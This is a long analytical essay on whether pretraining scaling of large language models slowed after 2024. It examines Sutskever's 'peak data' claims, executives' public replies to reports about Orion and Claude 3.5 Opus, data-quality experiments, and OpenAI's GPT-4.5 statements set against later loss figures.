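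Most reports of the talk gave his reason. The Decoder wrote that AI development was approaching the limits of available training data, and Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* also gave finite data as the cause. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quoted him as saying that "now we've run out", but the transcript has "peak data", which is different because production of a resource such as oil can stay high for years after its peak. Later labels tended to omit the reason. CoRecursive's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, a podcast episode that opens with the talk, shortened the whole argument to a "wall".

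### "Plateaued": the remark to Reuters

A month before Sutskever's Vancouver talk, Hu and Tong (2024) reported in the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that he had told them results from scaling up pretraining "have plateaued", a stronger claim than the one he made in Vancouver. That phrase is the reporters' paraphrase, and his direct quotes are vaguer. He said the 2010s "were the age of scaling", the industry was back in an "age of wonder and discovery", and "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He declined to say what his new company was doing, except that it was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining.

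In the Vancouver talk, Sutskever made a prediction and gave a reason for it. His remark to Reuters describes something that had already happened, so it needs evidence, but he offered neither evidence nor a reason. It is also unclear which results he meant. He may have meant that large models no longer reached the pretraining loss that the scaling curve predicted, or that bigger runs no longer improved finished products enough to be worthwhile. He may also have been thinking of particular runs that had gone badly, which would fit what three unnamed sources in the same article said about delays and disappointments at large laboratories.

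The press mostly chose the first meaning. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* said that Sutskever seemed to confirm that scaling laws were reaching their limits. Beebom's *LLM Scaling Has Hit a Wall; What’s Next For ChatGPT?* summarised him as saying that "LLM scaling has plateaued". This omits the word "pre-training", so the plateau seems to cover every kind of scaling, although the summary goes on to give his point about scaling the right thing. PC Gamer's *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall* joked that models had run out of Reddit arguments to scrape, which conflated a failure of the scaling law with a shortage of text. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining is only one part of development. This fairly answers the headlines, but Sutskever would probably have agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new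 AI age of discovery* recalls that around his company's funding round he complained that everyone talks about the scaling hypothesis and "Everyone neglects to ask, what are we scaling?"

### The interview of November 2025

Sutskever explained his view in more detail a year later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He still called data "very clearly finite", but said pretraining would run out of it "at some point", whereas in Vancouver in 2024 he had put the peak in the past. He also said that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. (That same month Vinyals, his co-author from 2014, who works at Google DeepMind, publicly disputed that scaling was over.) Sutskever said that when the data does run out, developers could turn to RL, a "souped-up" pretraining with a different recipe, or something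 else. The new recipe would be consistent with his Vancouver prediction, because pretraining would continue in a different form.

In the interview, Sutskever gave two further reasons to doubt pretraining that don't depend on the supply of text. The first was that models were already so big that another hundredfold increase in scale "would be different, for sure" but would not transform everything. He divided the field's history, very roughly, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s, so he uses the term loosely.

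That opinion is compatible with the scaling law. With the exponent from 2020, a hundred times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss. OpenAI's later experience gives some reason to think a fall of that order can still be transformative. Its models' loss on its own code fell by about a sixth between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. The comparison is rough because a sixth of the whole loss is a larger share of the reducible part, OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the fall took, and RL improved over the same years.

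His other reason, which he called the most fundamental, is that models generalise far worse than people. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data in a pretraining run and knows much less than the model, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the model's mistakes. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good vision and coordination, but it can't have prepared people for mathematics and programming, which they also learn quickly. Sutskever concludes that people simply have better machine learning. If he is right, training on a second internet's worth of data would give a model wider knowledge, but it would still generalise poorly. He said he had many opinions about how to fix this but that circumstances kept him from discussing them, so nobody outside his company can evaluate them.

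### Is usable data running out?

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was asked at NeurIPS 2025 whether pretraining was running out of data. According to an attendee's notes, he said he didn't quite buy it, because Gemini had trained on only a portion of the video data. Video is part of the internet, so this is a direct counterexample to the idea that developers had already used all the available data. It is a weaker counterexample to Sutskever's prediction, because the stock of video is finite too, and a run whose additional data is mostly video is arguably no longer pretraining as people knew it in 2024. Dean also called pretraining a zero-sum game for room in the model, so adding video leaves less room for other types of data. Because Google owns YouTube, rivals may not be able to train on as much video.

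Another of Dean's remarks supports Sutskever. Dean said the Gemini team spent plenty of time on filtering, partly because weaker models' output now circulates on the internet and can make a new model worse. So the internet is still growing, but some of the new text is text developers would rather remove.

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that filtering can help a great deal. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, and Jerry Han took a public body of training text and an open recipe for building a model, including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They trained small models on combinations of these, pairing old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, and used up to 10^19 operations per run. They scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks that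 consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because the training data differed between models and comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair.

At the largest size, moving from 2019 to 2025 data brought a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were nearly independent, since a statistical model that added their effects explained 88% of the variance in the scores. This suggests that the gains multiply, which would make the combined gain about 44-fold.

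The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Six years of work on collecting and sorting text thus produced much better training data from the same internet, an improvement that would not show up in a count of the internet's words.

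The experiment doesn't refute Sutskever, though. If better data was the main source of progress, progress will slow more when data stops improving, and Patel and Han themselves say that curation can improve a fixed dataset only so much. They leave open whether a data wall is near.

The small scale of the runs is another serious limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which is ten million times Patel and Han's largest run. By the usual rules of thumb (about six operations per parameter per token, and twenty tokens per parameter), a run of 10^19 operations needs roughly 6 billion tokens, which even the 2019 dataset could supply. So the experiment probably tested the quality of the data and barely tested its quantity, which was Sutskever's subject. Patel and Han add that quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to take in a lot of mediocre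 text and pick out what is useful. Strict filtering can even hurt them, because the developer then has to train on the same small selection dozens of times, and there is evidence that this works less well than using a larger, messier dataset. The easy benchmarks and the noise in the scores are further reasons not to assume that the 12.0 figure would hold at a frontier laboratory.

They also say in the article that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained", which bears on whether more compute requires more text. Developers train these models on far more text per parameter than would make the best use of the training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A developer at the top of that range could therefore make its model 100 times larger and use 100 times the compute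 on the same text, and only then reach the best ratio of text to parameters for training. The larger model would be far more expensive to serve to users, so a shortage of text would first raise the developer's running costs.

Synthetic data is the hardest part of the argument to test. In Vancouver, Sutskever listed it among the things that might come next and said that working out what the term meant was a big challenge. *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* quotes a comment by the researcher Shital Shah that explains the difficulty. Text that a model writes in answer to a prompt stays close to what the model has already read, so it adds little information. Shah proposes spending much more compute on each piece of text, for example by having a model reason at length about a hard problem, and then training on the result. He warns that this would take more compute than the scaling laws predict.

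If Shah's method works at scale, growing compute would become a source of data, removing the contrast between the two at the centre of the Vancouver argument. Sutskever had been interested in self-play, in which AI agents compete with one another, because it makes models from compute alone. By 2025 he thought that its older forms were good for little besides negotiation and strategy, but that the idea was being used in methods such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work. Patel and Han take it as obvious that the laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test this claim, and the laboratories haven't published what the data contributes.

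### The talk and the loss curves

Sutskever gave the talk while both published loss series were flat, well before they fell in 2026. The curves can't support the conclusion that he was right for about a year, or that he was wrong after that.

The flat part is poor evidence for a shortage of data. Less than three months after the talk, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which interrupted the flat part with a lower loss, so OpenAI evidently still had enough data to improve on GPT-4. Transformer attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper gains elsewhere, and doesn't mention data. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the start of 2025. A pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 of the chips then standard, for months. He calculated that releasing a model a hundred times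 larger every two years takes a tenfold increase in capacity every year, which he considers unrealistic. On this account, the weak step in Sutskever's argument, at least for 2025, was the undisputed premise that compute was growing, because it was growing too slowly for the next big run.

The fall in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining kept producing large gains well after December 2024, so anyone who took the talk to mean that those gains were over was wrong. But Sutskever set no date, and OpenAI hasn't said what its 2026 models trained on. If much of the new material was synthetic text, he could fairly say that pretraining as he knew it had ended. OpenAI also measures its loss on code, where a shortage of data may be easiest to get around, because developers can run a machine-written program to check that it works before training on it. A fall in loss on ordinary prose would be better evidence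 that the supply of text wasn't limiting progress.

Sutskever never defined "as we know it", and almost any change in the recipe could count as the end he predicted. This makes his claim hard to disprove, despite the word "unquestionably". Evidence against it would require a laboratory to train a much larger model on more of the same ordinary human text and publish a loss that matches the predicted scaling curve. No laboratory has published such a test.

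### What he knew and what he stood to gain

Sutskever is a better source on 2024 than on later years. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, so he could see the company's private loss curves and the early results of its large runs. The Decoder thinks he probably knew about o1 too, so his remark about scaling "the right thing" may have been based on something he had seen work. In November 2025, he told Patel that Gemini had got more out of pretraining and that companies now used more compute for RL than for pretraining. His source for both claims was what people say on Twitter, so they deserve no more weight than anyone else's reading of the same posts.

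Sutskever's incentives also changed when he left OpenAI. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It had less compute than the largest laboratories and no product to sell. A founder in that position gains if investors and recruits believe that scale is no longer enough and that new ideas will decide the race, and he told Patel that SSI was "squarely an 'age of research' company". When Patel pressed him, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion and that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and on product work, so the gap in pure research is smaller than it looks. Patel objected that public estimates had OpenAI spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. Sutskever replied that what matters is how a company uses its resources, and that the others split their training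 compute among many more projects. He added that researchers had proved important ideas on little hardware. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that he co-created, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. These examples show that a method can be discovered with little compute, but they are weaker evidence about building the best system with it, where he conceded that much more compute helps.

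Sutskever's reputation rested on scaling, so his statement about its limits is more credible than the same statement from a lifelong sceptic. He was also already well funded and could probably have raised more money by promising a bigger model, as others did.

In July 2026 SSI returned to scaling, this time to scale up its own research. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested in the company and gave it access to new chips that would raise its compute by an "order of magnitude". "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", Sutskever said. This is consistent with what he told Reuters in 2024, because he had always wanted to scale something. His company now depends on a chip maker's support, which is relevant to his claims about compute. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA*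 (2026) says SSI had previously worked on Google's chips, and Google's parent company is another of its investors.

By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some of its backers were thought to be pressing for a product, and that one of them expected a first model within days. A model that learned well from much less text would be the best evidence Sutskever could offer for his diagnosis, particularly if SSI published how much data and compute it had used. Nvidia was impressed by SSI's research after getting what it called rare access to it before investing, but Nvidia also sells the chips SSI will use to scale up that research.

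## Executives' replies to the reports of a slowdown, 2024 to early 2025

Sutskever's remark to Reuters appeared on 11 November 2024, between two longer reports that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had hoped. The reporters relied on unnamed insiders. Over the next few weeks, the heads of the three companies and Microsoft spoke publicly about the future of scaling. Much of the press took their remarks as denials of the reports, but most of the executives were talking about progress in AI as a whole, while the insiders had described particular models.

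### What insiders told The Information and Bloomberg

The Information, a subscription technology news site, published the first of these reports. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote that the language models behind ChatGPT appeared to be improving more slowly, and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate. They wrote mainly about Orion, OpenAI's internal name for the model it later released as GPT-4.5. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), posted on 9 November, employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It might not be reliably better at coding. Marketing AI Institute quotes the explanation given by OpenAI employees and researchers, that developers had already got most of what they could out of public text.

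Orion's reported early progress is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it sounds. Dataconomy (2024) relays that the model had reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, and infers that the other 80% was unlikely to add much. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, as tmychow estimated for GPT-4.5, it had already used twice GPT-4's compute by that point. With the 2020 scaling-law exponent, doubling the compute removes about 3% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes about 11%, so more than two-thirds of the expected improvement was still to come. The early result may have been slightly worse than the scaling law predicts, or it may have been in line with it, because a model usually performs worse in the middle of a run than it does after engineers reduce the size of the training steps at the end.

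Bloomberg followed on 13 November with a report on three companies, written by Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love (Willison, 2024). NDTV republished the text.

| Company | Model | What the sources told Bloomberg | Unnamed sources | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Orion | Missed the performance OpenAI wanted; a smaller step than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Two | Declined to comment |
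| Google | Next version of Gemini | Fell short of internal expectations | Three | "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini" |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus | Hard to develop; beat the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted | Two, one of them for the test results | Declined to comment; pointed to a podcast interview with Amodei |

Most of this falls under the fourth of the five claims, that a laboratory's last run went badly. Two sources blamed a shortage of coding data for part of Orion's weakness on coding questions it had not seen in training, which is a narrow version of the claim that data is running out. Bloomberg added that modest improvements might not justify the cost of building and running such models, which is the third claim. None of Bloomberg's sources claimed that the scaling law had failed. The closest was the person who said that 3.5 Opus had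 not improved as much as it should have for its size, but that person was talking about evaluation scores, and the law predicts loss.

The reports also described Orion before it was finished. OpenAI had completed an initial round of training in September, the coding results dated from late summer, and post-training was still under way in November. Even so, some coverage went well beyond what the insiders had said. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opens with the claim that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling".

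### Altman: "there is no wall"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" on X the day after Bloomberg's report. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records this as the full text and the time as 1.06 a.m. on 14 November. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024), the post was apparently a response to the reports, and OpenAI did not immediately answer a request for comment.

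Altman's post doesn't mention a model, method or measure, so it is unclear which of the five claims he was answering. O'Toole took him to mean that AI systems would keep advancing towards superhuman abilities and beyond. If so, he did not contradict The Information, whose reporters had written that one ingredient was improving more slowly and that OpenAI was working on others. If he meant pretraining, he could have been denying that the scaling law had failed, that data was short, or that bigger runs were no longer worthwhile.

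The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, replied that morning, "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?" Altman had already addressed this in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, quoted by Bloomberg. He said there would be no GPT-5 that year, that the models had become complex, and that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to". He mentioned "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" over how to use OpenAI's computing power, and expected the next big breakthrough to be agents. These remarks are much more informative than his post. They fit the explanation that OpenAI was short of chips and could make gains elsewhere with less computing power, which bears on the third and fifth claims.

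Another OpenAI employee, who posts as TheRealAdamG, was more specific. He wrote on 10 November, in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, that models such as o1 now had two dimensions of scaling, during training and during use. He added that the traditional kind, pretraining larger models for longer, "is absolutely still a thing". This contradicts the claim that the scaling law was dead, but it doesn't address the insiders' account of Orion, because the law could hold even if that model was disappointing.

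Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 Altman was telling fans to lower their expectations, amid rumours that OpenAI was on the brink of superintelligence. In the same article, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he believed that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" but that the company was still early in scaling it. His optimism is not evidence about Orion, because he was talking about a second route to better models, which can work well whether or not pretraining has become disappointing.

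Altman had reason to want people to stop using the word "wall". OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and Business Insider pointed out that raising that much puts companies under pressure to keep producing more powerful models.

### Amodei: a bet on scaling

Anthropic answered Bloomberg by referring its reporters to a five-hour episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, much of it an interview with Dario Amodei. The interview came out on 11 November, two days after The Information's story and two days before Bloomberg's, so Amodei had probably recorded it before either story appeared.

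Dario Amodei's remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast are more hedged than the headlines about them. In the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he calls scaling laws "empirical regularities" and says he will bet on their continuing but isn't certain. He compares scaling to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are bigger networks, longer training and more data, and which stops if any of them runs out. He says "nothing but inductive inference" supports the belief that the next two years will be like the last ten.

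Asked what might cause a slowdown, he starts with data. The internet may hold hundreds of trillions of words, but much of it is repetitive or written to please search engines, and in future much of it may come from AI. He thinks developers could run out of useful data but guesses that they won't, because models can generate more. He cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go above human level by playing against itself, with no human examples. He describes reasoning models as, in a way, another kind of synthetic data combined with RL. This answers the second claim directly, while accepting that ordinary text may run out. The AlphaGo Zero precedent is the weak point, because Go has fixed rules that settle who won, so a program can generate unlimited games and score them correctly, whereas most writing can't be scored by fixed rules.

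Amodei also says that larger models might stop improving for a reason nobody understands, and that developers might then need a new architecture or training technique. In the past, he says, numerical problems had made progress seem to level off until engineers found the fault. He adds, "I've seen no evidence of that so far". This is the nearest he comes to contradicting Bloomberg, whose source said that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found the gain smaller than it should have been. Amodei surely knew those results. Both statements could be true if he blamed the shortfall on one run rather than on scaling itself, but he did not tell listeners about the shortfall.

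When Fridman raises the idea that scaling is continuing, Amodei agrees and says there will "definitely be more powerful models coming from us", and that otherwise "we've deeply failed as a company". This is a promise about products, and Anthropic could keep it through better post-training alone.

Fridman also asked Amodei what explained the leap in programming ability in the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the October 2024 model that people came to call 3.6. Amodei answered that it was "across the board", in the pretraining and the post-training. Anthropic's later loss series shows the same pretraining loss for the June and October versions, so it doesn't support him if he meant that pretraining had improved between those two models. He may have meant the whole step from Claude 3, since he had just been praising the first 3.5 Sonnet too, and the loss did fall from Claude 3 Opus to that model.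 The ambiguity matters because he offered the rise in coding scores as a reason to expect rapid progress. Claude had gone from about 3% to about 50% in ten months on SWE-bench, which tests models on making real changes to existing software. Part of that rise seems to have come with no change in the base model.

Amodei was also asked about Claude 3.5 Opus, the model in Bloomberg's report. He gave no date but said that, as far as the company knew, the plan was still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic had removed mentions of its planned release from some web pages, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision to show only available models. The company never released a model with that name.

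Amodei told Fridman that companies' spending would rise from around a billion dollars to several billion in 2025 and more than ten billion in 2026, and that they had ambitions to build hundred-billion-dollar clusters by 2027. He had a large stake in continued scaling, because Anthropic could pay for its share of that spending only if investors believed scaling would continue.

### Pichai: "The low-hanging fruit is gone"

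Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, spoke at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024 (NBC New York, 2024). He said that progress was going to get harder in 2025, and that "The low-hanging fruit is gone. The hill is steeper" (MediaPost, *Google, OpenAI Chiefs Tout AI Innovations Next Year, Albeit More Difficult*). He thought the next stage would need "deeper breakthroughs" (TechRadar, *Google CEO expects AI development to slow down in 2025*, 2024).

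If anything, the remarks by Google's chief executive support the reports. A Google spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company was pleased with Gemini's progress, and three weeks later the chief executive said that the easy gains were over. However, he didn't confirm that the next Gemini had disappointed anyone, and his quoted remarks never mention pretraining. Landymore, in *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over*, found him vague on the technical question and noted that he did not dismiss scaling. The chief executive's remarks come closest to the third of the five claims, that more pretraining is no longer worth its cost, but even that is a generous reading, since he could have been talking about search, agents or the whole industry.

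Pichai said progress would get harder, and some headlines reported that it would get slower. Harder progress isn't necessarily slower, because a company can keep up its pace by spending more. According to MediaPost, Pichai was confident that 2025 would bring a lot of progress, with models that reasoned better and completed sequences of actions more reliably.

Pichai's admission of difficulty suited Google, though executives who admit to difficulty are usually more believable than those who deny it. In the passage that Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO* transcribes, he says that companies will have to set themselves apart through technical and algorithmic breakthroughs, for example in planning and reasoning. Earlier in the interview, he had called Google the most cited institution in the world for generative AI research. If the next stage depends more on research than on size, Google looks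 like a favourite.

### Nadella: from the wall to computing at the time of use

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed the subject twice in seven weeks and gave different answers. On 19 November 2024, he told a conference in Chicago that there was a lot of debate over whether scaling laws had hit a wall (Nadella, 2024, *Ignite Keynote*). He said that they were "not physical laws" but empirical observations, like Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips improve steadily. He welcomed the scepticism because it would motivate innovation. He then turned to computing at the time of use, where he said that, "if anything", a new scaling law was emerging, as in o1.

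UC Today's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024) reported that Nadella "unsurprisingly disagrees" with the idea of a plateau, but he hadn't said whether pretraining had reached one. A new scaling law for inference compute doesn't exactly fit any of the five claims. It is closest to the fifth, about new compute going to RL, because both describe better returns from compute used after pretraining. A company whose large runs were disappointing would still have had good reason to be excited about o1.

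In *AI Tour Keynote*, given in Bangalore on 7 January 2025, Nadella (2025) mentioned the debate again and this time named pretraining. He said Microsoft believed that the scaling laws were "absolutely still great" and would continue to work, "but they do become harder", because datasets and parameter counts grow and keeping so many chips working in step becomes a bigger engineering problem. Of the four chief executives' replies, this is the plainest answer to the first claim, but it states a belief and cites no result. His remark that scaling becomes harder also partly concedes the third claim, since a harder run generally costs more. Nadella's position was softer than that of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who told a podcast in July 2024 that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up".

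Neither speech contradicts the reports, which described no Microsoft model. Microsoft stood to gain from either kind of scaling, because it rents out the computers for both and was already selling a Copilot feature built on o1. In the Bangalore speech, Nadella also announced $3 billion of new investment in cloud capacity in India. Jensen Huang also disputed reports that AI progress had slowed, according to Business Insider. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to the developers and profits from larger training runs whatever their results.

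### Unnamed insiders and named executives

The executives said very little that anyone could later show to be wrong, although, unlike the insiders, they could in principle be held to their words. Altman's "there is no wall," for example, gave no date or measure. The insiders made claims that outsiders could check within months, and most of those hold up.

One of Bloomberg's sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion before early 2025, and the company released it as GPT-4.5 in February. Two sources said Orion was a smaller step up from OpenAI's existing models than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, about a third as much. Anthropic did not release its larger model. The sources' claim about Gemini remains unverified because Google has not published a comparable series of losses.

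A third newspaper supported the earlier reports in December 2024. According to Marcus in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal reported that the Orion project faced rising costs and inadequate results. Marcus had a two-year-old prediction to defend, but he was citing someone else's reporting. The outlets don't reveal whether they spoke to the same people, so the three reports could rest on a handful of sources.

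Anonymous sources also select themselves, since an employee who is happy with a model has less reason to call a reporter. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, wrote on 10 November that The Information's headline was "technically correct" but would leave casual readers believing that AI progress was slowing, the opposite of what he was hearing from people inside the large laboratories. His objection was fair, because RL was improving OpenAI's products quickly while its base models hardly changed. The technology investor Marc Andreessen overlooked that improvement when he said, according to Business Insider, that models weren't getting noticeably better.

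Altman and Amodei would have seen everything their own companies measured, while an employee who had tested Orion might have seen only one version of it. Yet the insiders revealed more than the executives did, perhaps partly because a chief executive can't easily discuss a disappointing model that the company still hopes to sell. The law may also have mattered. Pichai and Nadella, who used the word "harder", ran Alphabet and Microsoft, listed companies whose chiefs risk legal trouble if they mislead investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were private. But four people are too few to establish a pattern, and all four might have chosen the same words under any rules.

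The insiders' description of the slowdown has held up better than their explanation, a shortage of good data. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code later fell much further, so if OpenAI was short of data in 2024, it found a way around the shortage, at least for code.

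## OpenAI from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model code-named Orion that unnamed employees had described as a disappointment. OpenAI's leaders now had to explain in public what the company's largest pretraining run had achieved. They discussed it several times before the middle of 2026, and their account changed considerably. OpenAI had the loss figures throughout, but nobody outside the company could compare them with these statements until November 2026.

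### GPT-4.5 and "the same returns"

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), called the model the company's largest and best for chat. It described two ways of advancing AI, reasoning and "unsupervised learning", which here means pretraining, and presented GPT-4.5 as the next step in pretraining. OpenAI had used more compute and data and changed the architecture and optimization method. The post ended with the claim that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The *GPT-4.5 system card*, the model's safety document, said that GPT-4.5 built on GPT-4o and "scales pre-training further".

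The launch post included benchmark scores, in per cent, for GPT-4.5, the earlier chat model GPT-4o and a small reasoning model, o3-mini.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

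GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but a much smaller model with reasoning training easily beat GPT-4.5 at maths and on one of the two coding tests. GPT-4.5's clearest advantage over GPT-4o was in factual knowledge. It answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. Pretraining a bigger model on more text should produce this kind of gain.

According to Sherwood News, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but that it was "a giant, expensive model" and "won't crush benchmarks". He also apologised for running out of GPUs, which delayed the wider release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers.

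Fortune also noticed that the technical paper released with the model had contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI deleted within hours for unclear reasons. In the launch post, the company called GPT-4.5 "a model at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning". Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI's best base model wasn't its most capable product.

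Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made the most specific claim in an interview a few hours before GPT-4.5's release (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Kantrowitz asked whether similar additions of compute and data still brought the same returns at this size, or whether returns were starting to tail off. Chen answered that "we are seeing the same returns". He explained that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". He said the name also followed from this, since the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 had been predictable too.

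This claim about the scaling law could be checked, because it says OpenAI compared a prediction with a result, but Chen gave neither number. He did give other numbers that readers could check the same day. He said people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o by "a margin of 60%" in everyday use and almost 70% of the time for productivity and knowledge work. The three win rates in OpenAI's launch post were 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2%. The difference is small, but he rounded in the company's favour.

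The loss figures from November 2026 allow a rough test of "the same returns". If each half step in the version number means about ten times the compute, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 were equal steps in compute. On a single scaling curve, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so each fall should be slightly smaller than the one before. With the 2020 exponent, it should be 0.89 times as large, whatever the floor is. Loss on OpenAI's code fell by about 0.08 in the first step, so it should have fallen by about 0.07 in the second, to about 0.84. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, so it fell by less than half the expected amount.

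Chen may still have been right. GPT-4 may have gained from better data or methods as well as from compute, which would make the first fall in loss unusually large and a poor guide to the second. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could also explain the gap. If the newer tokens were 5% longer, the same invented figure as before, GPT-4.5's loss would be about 0.83 in GPT-4's units, almost exactly on the curve. Chen may also have been talking about benchmark scores. OpenAI hasn't published the projection he mentioned, which would settle the matter.

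### What the GPT-4.5 team said about the run

In April 2025 Altman interviewed three members of the team in a video called "Pre-Training GPT-4.5". According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of software-generated notes, the team had started about two years earlier, when they knew that a big new cluster of chips was coming, and had spent roughly a year on planning and trial runs before training began. They aimed for a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, though no test measures this. The work took hundreds of people.

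The team started the run with unresolved problems because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. Hardware failed often in the early months, as it tends to with a new generation of chips. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a passage Lockwood quotes that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several at once. Faults with apparently unrelated symptoms puzzled the engineers for some time. They voted on the most likely cause, and the actual one got the fewest votes. All the faults came from one bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks, on a code path that most users never reach.

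Some of this supports Chen, who had told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops, diagnoses and restarts its runs, and that reports of trouble with GPT-4.5 described normal practice. But the team also said that changes it made during the run helped more than expected. If so, the finished model didn't come from the recipe OpenAI had based its projection on. It could have matched the projection partly because those improvements offset losses from bugs, which would make the result weaker evidence for the scaling law than Chen's account suggests.

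The team said that data limited the next model. Altman said, "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". A team member called the transformer spectacular at making productive use of data, but said there was "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain". People learn far more from the same amount of text. The team expected research to shift from compute efficiency to data efficiency, with improvements of "10% here, 20% there" adding up over time. Sutskever had said similar things in Vancouver four months earlier, but the OpenAI team thought scaling laws would "probably keep going for a long time", and treated the shortage of data as an engineering problem that they had started to work on.

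Altman's remark about compute is hard to reconcile with other statements from that year. OpenAI had run out of GPUs in February. In June, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel breaks down OpenAI's compute ceiling, China's robotics dominance* (2025), Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis said that GPT-4.5 had used all of OpenAI's cluster capacity, and that the company couldn't attempt a larger run until its Stargate data centre in Texas opened later in the year. In the meantime it was making gains through efficiency, for example with GPT-4.1. Transformer adds that companies didn't have enough chips in one place for a big enough run, even if they had stopped using them for anything else.

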